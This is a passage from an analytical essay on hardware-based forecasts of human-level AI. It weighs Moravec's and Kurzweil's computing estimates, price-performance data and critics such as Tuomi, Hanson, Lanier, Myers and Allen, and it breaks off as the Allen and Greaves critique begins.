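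Kurzweil dates the Singularity separately, and AI Impacts reconstructs his reasoning from the main text of the book. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines, so each year's production would add at least 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil did not think this would be disruptive enough to count as the Singularity. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's production to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He has kept to this forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with machines.

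This date is much less solid than the date for a single brain. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 15 years takes 30 doublings, one every six months, which is faster than Kurzweil's own curve. That curve passes 10^17 around 2026 and reaches 10^26 in 2049, so the appendix and the main text disagree at both ends. AI Impacts also found no clear reason for the factor of a billion. It might be an upper limit on the computing a great disruption would need, but Kurzweil does not explain why computing production equal to all human brains would change so little in the early 2030s. With a factor of a thousand, his date would have been years earlier.

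### How much an error matters

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power equals about ten doublings of price-performance. It moves the crossing date by ten years if price-performance doubles every year and by 25 years if it doubles every 2.5 years.

Kurzweil's two figures for the brain, 10^16 and 10^19, differ by a factor of 1,000, but on his accelerating curve a $1,000 machine reaches the higher figure less than nine years after the lower one. Crossing Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17, takes about 13 years if computing per dollar doubles every year and 33 years if it doubles every 2.5 years. Uncertainty about the brain is therefore tolerable only if computing improves as fast as Kurzweil believed, so the accuracy of the price data is important.

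### Tuomi's challenge to the data

The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that popular versions of the law had never been true. He fitted trends to the number of transistors on Intel's processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the 1970s, 33 months from the late 1980s, and 54 months across the first Pentium families. The often-repeated figure of 18 months fits especially badly. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and doubling every 18 months would have given its successor in 2000 about 1.5 billion instead of 42 million.

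Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts measured speed per dollar, so transistor counts do not bear on them directly. Two of Tuomi's other objections do. One was that computing power has no fixed meaning. How much work a computer does at a million instructions per second depends on how much data each instruction handles, and the standard speed tests kept changing as people used computers for new things. A chart that runs from adding machines to personal computers must therefore combine several different measures.

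His other objection came from economists' price indexes, which estimate how much the price of a computer has fallen after allowing for improvements in quality. By the early 1990s they showed declines of 20 to 30% a year. Tuomi miscalculated the halving time as 45 or 32 months. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23. Even the faster decline is slower than the 18-month rate he was testing.

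The same studies partly support the claim of acceleration. In one set of estimates that Tuomi cites, the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34% from 1989 to 1994 and by 41% from 1994 to 1999, when it was halving every 16 months. But another economist, using a different method, put the decline in the late 1990s at only 17% a year, a halving every 45 months. These indexes cover the whole computer, including its screen and disk drives, and weight improvements by how much buyers value them. Doubling the processor's speed therefore does not halve the machine's adjusted price, so price-performance in Moravec's sense could have improved faster than the indexes suggest.

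Kurzweil had already answered a similar complaint from Lanier, who asked whether he was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the trend became clearer as he added more machines, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 was better value than a computer from 2001. But the question was how fast prices had fallen and whether the fall was accelerating, not whether they had fallen at all, and comparing the two ends of the century can't settle either point.

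*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, gave the long trend firmer support. Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices and measured how quickly each could do a standard set of tasks. Performance had improved since the days of manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. That is 41 to 46 doublings, or one every two to two and a half years if spread over a century. He also found that prices had fallen much faster by his measures than in the official statistics, which favours Moravec and Kurzweil over Tuomi. However, he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A sudden change of pace when electronics arrived gives less reason than a steady acceleration would to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. The study is also not wholly independent of Moravec,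 because it used one of his formulas as a measure of performance.

### What the hardware did

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: 10^12 in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | Before 2030 | By 2025, with 16-bit numbers |
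| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2023 | Not reached |

The supercomputer forecasts did well. The US government's ASCI Red passed 10^12 operations per second in 1996. Japan's Earth Simulator was the first to pass 10^13 on the standard test for ranking supercomputers, reaching about 3.6 × 10^13 in 2002. It cost far more than $10 million, but Moravec reported in his 2004 note that Virginia Tech had passed 10^13 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, so his 1988 forecast came true at least five years early.

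A graphics card, a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, is now the best value among cheap machines. Manufacturers designed these cards for video games, but they also suit neural networks, which need enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. In 2016 Nvidia sold one for $1,200 that did 1.1 × 10^13 operations per second. The RTX 5080, released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13.

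Those figures are for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. Neural networks often work well with less precise numbers, which the same card can process faster. It does more than 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three digits, and about 9 × 10^14 with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. (Nvidia advertises twice the second figure, but it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.) These are peak speeds for multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary programs run much more slowly.

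On this evidence, Moravec's forecast of 10^14 for $1,000 came true on time if low-precision arithmetic counts. However, he had in mind a general-purpose computer, and a graphics card is more specialised, though far less so than Deep Blue. The price also covers only the card, not the rest of the computer.

Memory is a bigger problem for his forecast. At his ratio of one megabyte for each MIPS, a machine that matches the brain needs 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5080 has about 16,000, roughly one six-thousandth of that. He expected memory to keep pace with speed, but on these cards it has not.

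Kurzweil's forecast was much too early. In 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of his 10^16 calculations per second with 32-bit numbers, and less than a tenth with 4-bit numbers. His curve gives 5 × 10^16 for that year, about 900 times the card's 32-bit speed. The curve passes the card's actual speed in about 2016, so the hardware was about nine years behind.

### Slower price-performance and larger budgets

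Comparing the 2016 and 2025 cards gives a doubling time of about three years at 32-bit precision, with or without a correction for inflation. Allowing the newer card to use 16-bit numbers shortens this to a little over two years, but gains from shortening numbers are limited because a number needs at least one bit. The computing speed a dollar buys rose by a factor of about six at 32 bits and about 12 at 16 bits over this period, while yearly doubling would have raised it by a factor of more than 300. If 32-bit price-performance continues to double every three years from 2025, $1,000 will not buy 10^16 calculations per second until the late 2040s.

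Heat is part of the explanation. Until about 2005, manufacturers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without using more power per square millimetre of chip. Since then, faster switching has produced more heat than a chip can shed, so designers have had to get most of their extra speed by adding units that work in parallel.

Total computing power grew much faster than price-performance because companies spent more. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors in Memphis. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's peak speed is about 10^20, a million times Moravec's figure for a brain. At $25,000 or more each, the processors alone would cost at least $2.5 billion. Moravec had doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person, and for the largest machines this assumption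 about spending mattered more than his price trend. A budget 125 times as large buys about seven doublings of computing power at once, while falling prices would take 21 years to provide them at one doubling every three years.

This history also counts against Kurzweil's equations. In his model, a growing budget makes price-performance improve faster and faster. Budgets grew, but the doubling time lengthened. Some of this slowdown may be a temporary effect of demand, since competition for scarce processors raises their price even if they cost no more to make. But if each new generation of chips takes more research than the last, as in the case where a is below 1, growing budgets can keep price-performance rising without making it accelerate.

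## Moravec's case that computing power sets the pace of AI

Moravec gave reasons for expecting the software for human-level AI to follow soon after cheap hardware. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*, he wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He based this on the history of AI, which had made little progress while computers were slow and much more once they got faster. He also argued that evolution had produced intelligence by trial and error, so engineers with fast enough computers could do the same.

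### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec, AI researchers got almost none of the benefit. A typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to run on in 1960 and still had about that much in 1990. He called this period the "big freeze".

AI researchers' computers stayed at roughly 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s because spending on each machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. AI began with only a few research centres, and sponsors who hoped for military and commercial benefits bought them some of the largest computers of the day. Support fell after the first programs disappointed and again after the Vietnam War, while the number of research groups grew. By Moravec's figures, the price of a typical AI computer fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000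 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on they got the full benefit of better hardware. A typical program had 30 MIPS available by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Many of Moravec's colleagues expected human-level machines to take centuries, because half a century of work had produced machines that barely matched the abilities of an insect. He answered that past progress was a poor guide, since the computers had not improved for 30 of those years.

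The field did make some progress during the freeze. In his 1978 essay, Moravec listed an MIT program that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in them. Other programs understood English sentences with restricted grammar, or spoken commands from a vocabulary of about a hundred words. New ideas could therefore produce results without faster computers. He found the results most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people do without effort.

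### The ladder of abilities

Moravec's most detailed evidence came from computer vision. He listed what programs could do with a live camera image at each level of speed.

| Speed | Ability |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Track complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
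| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last entry is an extrapolation. Existing programs took about an hour to find objects in clutter on a 10-MIPS computer. A machine a thousand times as fast would finish in under four seconds. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because the software already existed and needed only a faster computer. It is also the kind of demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976.

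Another of Moravec's examples shows why speed can matter even to people who are willing to wait. In 1996 a program called EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 60 years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. On a 1-MIPS machine the run would have taken nearly five years, and few researchers would have started it without knowing whether it would succeed.

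Slow computers also limited how many ideas researchers could test. Moravec's own program for steering a vehicle by camera in the 1970s needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped, which took hours. Some promising changes, such as taking pictures more often, took little programming but would have made each test take days or weeks, so trying them was impractical.

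Reading and speech programs also improved along with their hardware. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, as 10-MIPS computers became widely available. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words of continuous speech from any English speaker. It used a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

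But the software was changing as well. The early reading programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. A program from 1998 differed from one from 1988 in its methods and data as well as its speed, so the correlation can't show how much each contributed. Moravec could plausibly reply that only faster computers made so much learning practical, but people still had to invent the learning methods and collect the recordings.

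Moravec expected learning to become more important as programs grew. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify how 100 billion neurons connect, so he inferred that experience must shape much of the brain. Robot programs had grown from a few hundred thousand bytes of hand-written code to tens of millions of bytes, most of it learned. He planned to have the factory computers described earlier do this learning.

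Moravec's examples stop at 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain. He said there was little data beyond that point because careers were too short and computer memories too small for more elaborate experiments. His forecast assumes that the pattern continues through another 10,000-fold increase in computing power.

### Chess as the exception

Chess programs escaped the freeze because a strong chess machine brought its maker free publicity. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess, often by lending their best machines. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open Championship on a computer that Moravec described as about 20 times as fast as the ones earlier chess programs had used. Ken Thompson of AT&T built a chess machine, Belle, with circuits that found all the legal moves in a position at once, and Deep Blue later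 used 256 chips descended from that design. On Moravec's chart, the rating of the best programs rises from 800 in 1956, which he compared to an infant's play, to over 2,700 in 1997, the level of a world champion.

Comparing chess with other AI research supports Moravec's case, because chess programmers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers but had faster machines, and they made steadier progress. He credited most of that progress to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. He gave some credit to a handful of good ideas, to stored openings and endings, and to better ways of scoring positions.

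Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are few and exact, and a program that plays badly will usually play better if it can look further ahead. Nobody had a program that would have become good at understanding stories or managing a household just by running ten million times faster.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec's second argument concerned how researchers would find the right software. Human intelligence evolved through the selection of variations that helped animals survive, without anyone understanding how it worked. In his 1976 essay, Moravec added that intelligent behaviour had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a primitive animal with a simple net of nerve cells, yet an octopus in one film worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach the lobster inside. Moravec reasoned that if intelligent behaviour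 had evolved separately in different lineages, it was probably not so hard to build.

He also explained how trial and error could produce something so complicated. Suppose a design has 30 parts and each part can take two forms. Testing every combination requires 2^30 trials, about a billion. A designer who works on the parts in six groups of five, one group at a time, needs only 6 × 2^5 = 192 trials, plus some more to fit the groups together. The work grows exponentially with the size of each group but only in proportion to the number of groups. A design found this way will probably be less efficient than the best possible one and use more components. This is a reason for hardware to come first, since people who rely on trial and error need more computing power than people who know the best design.

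For this method to work, every stage must be useful in itself. Each of our ancestors had to survive, and Moravec expected each generation of robots to survive by doing jobs that customers would pay for. He planned for four decades of robot development to correspond roughly to 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, a pace ten million times as fast. Engineers could also "cheat", as he put it, by looking at how animal brains had solved a problem.

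Evolution shows that a path to intelligence exists, but the path may be long. Moravec estimated that natural intelligence had taken at most 10^18 survival experiments, including all the failures. Repeating them all at one per second would take about 30 billion years. Moravec assumed that people would need far fewer, because they can predict the results of simple changes and had already done much of the work. His argument therefore depends on how many trials human insight can save, and McCarthy thought the field lacked the necessary insight. In his 1976 comments, McCarthy also noted that evolution cannot reach some possible designs, so the path that animals took may not be the best one for engineers.

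Moravec's own forecasts suggest that progress was slower than he had expected. In 1991 he thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. By 1998 AI programs had about 500 times as much power as in 1990, but in his replies to commentators he now expected lizard-like competence by 2010.

### Fields limited by knowledge

In a 1998 commentary, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers, he wrote, had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected slow computers to hold them back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. Hanson saw no particular reason for ability in those fields to rise with computing speed.

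Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. Most intelligence was unconscious, he wrote, and needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but he said that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide it.

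Hanson's objection matters even if Moravec was right about vision and speech, because human-level AI must do nearly everything that people can do. If some of those abilities depend on knowledge that is slow to collect, they will determine when human-level AI arrives, however quickly the others improve.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Włodzisław Duch, whose reply about microtubules had supported Moravec, was more critical of the emphasis on speed. He called speed "just one necessary condition" and said that an intelligent machine also needed the right structure. In his view, researchers still had to work out how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and how to give a machine common sense. He cited a Japanese project that had advertised the speed of its computers but, he thought, had achieved little.

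Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, explains that the designers assumed the central function of future machines would be logical inference from stored knowledge. They measured speed in logical inferences per second, each inference being a step that derives a new statement from known ones. In 1989 the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had first expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut*. By then their main goal was parallel processing, in which many processors share the work. A 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins' *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, put the cost at $400 million and said that the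 project had missed many of its goals.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, confirmed that the project had met its target of 100 million inferences per second. Bibel, a sympathetic evaluator, judged it an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". *What is PIM?*, a description of the hardware, gives a speed of about 3,600 MIPS for one full-size machine with 512 processors. That is thousands of times the power of an AI computer during the freeze, but about 1/28,000 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

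Japan's Fifth Generation project is good evidence that speed alone does not produce useful AI, because a fast machine for logical inference helps only if the task requires inference. It is a weaker test of Moravec's claim, because by his estimate the machine was still far too slow for human-level AI, and it was ready only near the end of the project, so researchers had little time to experiment with it. The hardware also had a commercial problem, since conventional processors kept getting faster every year while the Japanese engineers were developing special ones. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers saw the lack of competitive hardware as the project's main failure.

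Moravec replied to Duch that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. He wrote that a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, yet AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a strong argument that a large brain is necessary, but Duch had already granted that speed was necessary, and the comparison does not show that speed is enough. Moravec had noted in 1976 that elephants and killer whales have brains six or seven times the size of ours. He was willing to conclude that people might not be the most intelligent animals, but McCarthy thought they probably were.

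### Whose computer sets the pace

Hanson also objected that Moravec had not said whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, a sponsor could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show that this machine had also stayed slow from 1960 to 1990.

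Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for serious supercomputers, nearly all of which went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Some AI laboratories did have the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but its slow internal communication made it unsuitable for many programs. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot software on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He said that firing people and giving all of AI's equipment to 1% of its sites would make each of those sites 100 times as powerful, an advantage of about seven years, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%.

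Hanson noticed that the plan would still work. A hundredfold gain followed by a 90% cut leaves ten times as much computing for each remaining researcher, equivalent to more than three years of hardware progress. Moravec then conceded that computing power was the pacing factor only "under current circumstances". If somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second overnight, he said, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

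Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second, so his concession means that researchers who suddenly received enough hardware would not have human-level AI at once. His forecast therefore depends on hardware improving gradually while researchers solve the other problems.

### A model with researchers and workstations

Four days later Moravec turned his view into a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation, which does 100 MIPS in year 1. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS. That is a million times the power of the first workstation, or about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each succeed in year 20. If a sponsor keeps only N of them and divides the same computer budget among those who remain, the hardware is ready in about year

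20 − log₂(1,000/N).

Moravec worked out four cases. The last column below multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years they have.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher, per year | Year of AI | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

The dates assume that the smaller groups can make all the necessary discoveries. Ten researchers would have to do in 140 researcher-years what 1,000 researchers did in 20,000 researcher-years, so each would have to be about 143 times as productive with 100 times the computing power. Moravec did not believe they could. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, most people could not afford to run the result for several more years.

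Another commentator, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec thought the whole project would cost hundreds of millions, and too few people expected it to pay off. He preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", because computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to the money spent.

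Hanson replied that the model was incomplete. It needed what economists call a production function, here a formula for the rate of successful discoveries given the number of researchers and the power of their computers. The answer depends on the formula. All four of Moravec's plans spend the same $100 million a year on computers. If discoveries depended only on total computing, the ten researchers would make them no faster than the thousand and would not finish by year 14.

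Hanson also reasoned that if a project could add workers without losing efficiency, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough. This is implausible because many discoveries build on earlier ones. If the work takes years however many people do it, software will be ready when the hardware is only if researchers have already done most of the work on slower machines. By Moravec's own account, slow machines make that difficult.

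Hanson later found a reason to take hardware more seriously. In a 2013 blog post, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he noted that algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware. He quoted estimates that each accounted for roughly half of the progress in chess programs. Perhaps people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them, or perhaps they already know better algorithms that are worth using only on larger machines. In either case, faster hardware would cause better software, as Moravec believed. As a test, Hanson proposed that if he was right, algorithms that must work one step at a time should now improve more slowly, because computers had stopped getting much faster at such work.

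Economists have since tried to estimate a production function for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined computing K and researchers' labour L into a total research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ sets the weight of computing, and σ measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with few researchers can largely make up for the shortage with more computing. If σ is close to 0, it needs the two in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

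Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. They measured how far the companies responded by using more computing per researcher. From this they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, at about 2.6, which makes computing a good substitute for people. But AI models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment may have needed more computing than before. When they replaced each company's raw computing with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models, their estimate of σ was about zero.

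They could not tell which version was right, because they had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of AI research, leaves out the computing used for experiments, though it notes that this could be a bottleneck. If σ is near zero, the scarcer input sets the pace. Moravec could then be right both that slow computers held AI back before 1990 and that a sudden abundance of computing would leave researchers short of something else.

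## Kurzweil and his critics on whether software keeps up with hardware

Moravec expected researchers to find the software largely by trial and error as their machines improved. Kurzweil had a more definite plan, which he described in *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge. He agreed that hardware alone was not sufficient, but he thought people already had a working example of the software to study in "the human brain itself".

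### Kurzweil's plan

Kurzweil described the brain as several hundred regions, each with its own types of neuron and pattern of connections. Researchers would scan a region in detail, work out how it processes information, and write a program that does the same. Engineers would then combine these programs with other AI methods. He expected detailed models of all the regions within 30 years, which he called a conservative estimate. Elsewhere in the Edge reply, he predicted that the software would arrive around 2030, about ten years after the hardware.

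Kurzweil's main evidence was progress in brain scanning, whose speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth he said were doubling every year. He also cited Lloyd Watts's finished model of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. The model's performance matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. When used as the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier recognisers could not do.

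Watts showed that the method could work. But hearing, like the retina, is a favourable case, because experimenters control the input exactly and have a good idea of what the output should be. A dozen regions are also only a few per cent of the brain's several hundred, and the rest might be harder.

Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors. In his own companies, three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain per person, or one doubling every seven years, which is close to his estimate. But over 30 years, productivity that doubles every six years grows 32-fold, while hardware that doubles every year improves a billionfold. If the amount of code people had to write grew in proportion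 to the power of their machines, they would fall far behind.

Kurzweil thought programmers would not have to write all the detail themselves. In his own field, pattern recognition, he used what he called self-organising methods, including neural networks, Markov models (which treat speech as a chain of states with a probability for each step) and genetic algorithms (which vary and select candidate solutions). With these methods, the programmer writes a fairly short procedure and the detail comes from data. But he agreed with Lanier that a giant evolutionary search would get stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but far from the best, so he wanted to copy the overall design from the brain.

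*Responses to contrarianism in AI* includes an extract from Kurzweil's 2005 book in which he replied to what he called the "criticism from software". He granted that software improves more slowly than hardware but said that it was accelerating too. He noted that search engines and games routinely used AI techniques that had been research projects ten years earlier.

### Lanier's objection

Lanier, best known for his work on virtual reality, had argued in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that faster computers were not leading to better software. As an example, he described a program on his laptop that, around 1990, took about an hour to index his files so that he could search them by content. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, the indexing had to run overnight.

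Lanier's explanation was partly mathematical. Making a problem twice as large usually more than doubles the work. If the work grows as the square of the amount of data, a computer that is ten times as fast and holds ten times as much data needs ten times as long to process it all. Indexing also takes longer when disk capacity grows faster than the computer's ability to read the disk, as it had on Lanier's machine. If capacity grows a hundredfold and reading speed tenfold, indexing that took an hour takes ten, however fast the processor is.

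Lanier also thought that large programs were brittle, so that a small error can stop the whole program. As programs grow, they accumulate old code, and programmers spend increasing effort on incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Faster chips make this worse, because companies rush out new versions to exploit them and nobody has time to make the next programmer's job easier. He suggested a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up whatever the hardware engineers provide.

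He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. He wrote later in the Edge essay that the important question was whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because large programs have to be that way. He saw some support for the second answer in evolution. Germs adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In every example he knew, the part of a system that could change fast could not change much. He therefore doubted that Moore's Law could overcome these problems without new ideas that nobody had foreseen.

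Kurzweil replied by citing the price of speech recognition software. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. The price had halved about every 2.4 years while the software became much better.

This is good evidence that software had not stood still, but Lanier had already made an exception for speech recognition. Price is also a poor measure of progress in programming. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a program with many more customers can sell for much less. The newer program also ran on a much faster computer, and Kurzweil did not separate that advantage from the improvement in the software.

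Kurzweil had a better answer to the mathematical point. The brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so methods that keep the amount of work manageable must exist. Lanier's comparison also involved a growing pile of files, whereas the brain Kurzweil wanted to match stays the same size. If the brain estimates are roughly right, a fast enough computer can run the program once somebody has it. Lanier's objection then applies mainly to writing the program, and the existence of brains does not show that this will be quick. Kurzweil also repeated his thesis that evolution speeds up, but this leaves open whether large programs get harder to improve.

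### The genome argument

Kurzweil argued that the brain is easier to copy than its 100 trillion connections suggest, because its design is in the genome and must be much simpler than the finished organ. The human genome is about 800 million bytes, and much of it is repetitive, with one sequence, ALU, occurring hundreds of thousands of times. In 2001 he put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes. He added that only a few tens of thousands of bytes separate people from their primate ancestors.

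It takes about 37 bits to record which of the brain's 100 billion neurons a connection leads to. For 100 trillion connections that is nearly 500 trillion bytes, about ten million times the size of a 50-million-byte genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections, as Moravec had also noted, and must instead contain rules for growing them, with a good deal of repetition and randomness.

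Kurzweil's figures are too low if they refer to lossless compression, which allows a computer to restore the original exactly. Compression programs shrink the genome by much less, because the repeated sequences have mutated and no longer match. Reaching tens of millions of bytes requires discarding sequences on the assumption that they do nothing. Kurzweil's argument still holds after this correction, since even 800 million bytes is more than 500,000 times smaller than the list of connections.

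In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He compared the genome to a seed that starts a process, with later events adding more information. He wrote that one cannot work out how much information went into operating systems and games by counting the transistors in the Intel processor that runs them. Kurzweil had pointed out that the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times. Myers agreed that its neurons share a common plan, but said that each is unique, that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them.

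Kurzweil had claimed only that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its surroundings. The neurologist Steven Novella replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also doubted that the brain's connections were as repetitive as Kurzweil supposed, since each copy of a module connects to different parts of the brain and body.

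Kurzweil said he had never proposed using the genome to work out how the brain functions. He was answering people who thought a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. In his 2011 reply to Paul Allen, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, he accepted that experience adds a significant amount of information, but pointed out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

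A more exact version of the argument helps to settle this. Let the information in a thing be the length of the shortest program that produces it. In principle, a program could produce an adult brain by simulating its growth from a fertilised egg. It would need the genome, a description of the rest of the egg, the laws of physics, and everything that affected the brain from outside. Apart from a small fixed allowance for the simulator,

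information in the brain ≤ genome + rest of the egg + physics + outside influences.

Myers was right that the genome alone sets no limit on the information in a brain, because the last term, outside influences, may be enormous. Games are an outside influence on a processor in the same sense. Much of what a child learns from is light, sound and speech, which a machine can also receive. But the protein interactions Myers emphasised add nothing to the total, since they follow from the other terms. Random events during growth do add information, but a designer need not copy them, since identical twins have differently wired brains and both can think. Kurzweil's answer is sound for a machine that learns, but not for one that has to copy a particular adult.

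The design of a learning brain can therefore be short, at least compared with the brain itself, but it may still be very hard to find. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, which allow 2^400,000,000 possible designs, far too many to search. The genome is a design known to work, but only a living cell can read it. To use it directly, a programmer would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, which would take far more computing power than any of the estimates for the brain. To find a program that needs less, someone must work out what the finished circuits do, and the genome argument includes no estimate of how long that takes.

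### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*Technology Review*, October 2011) that the singularity would take a very long time to arrive. They wrote that running existing software faster was not enough. Smarter software required "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had only begun to develop.

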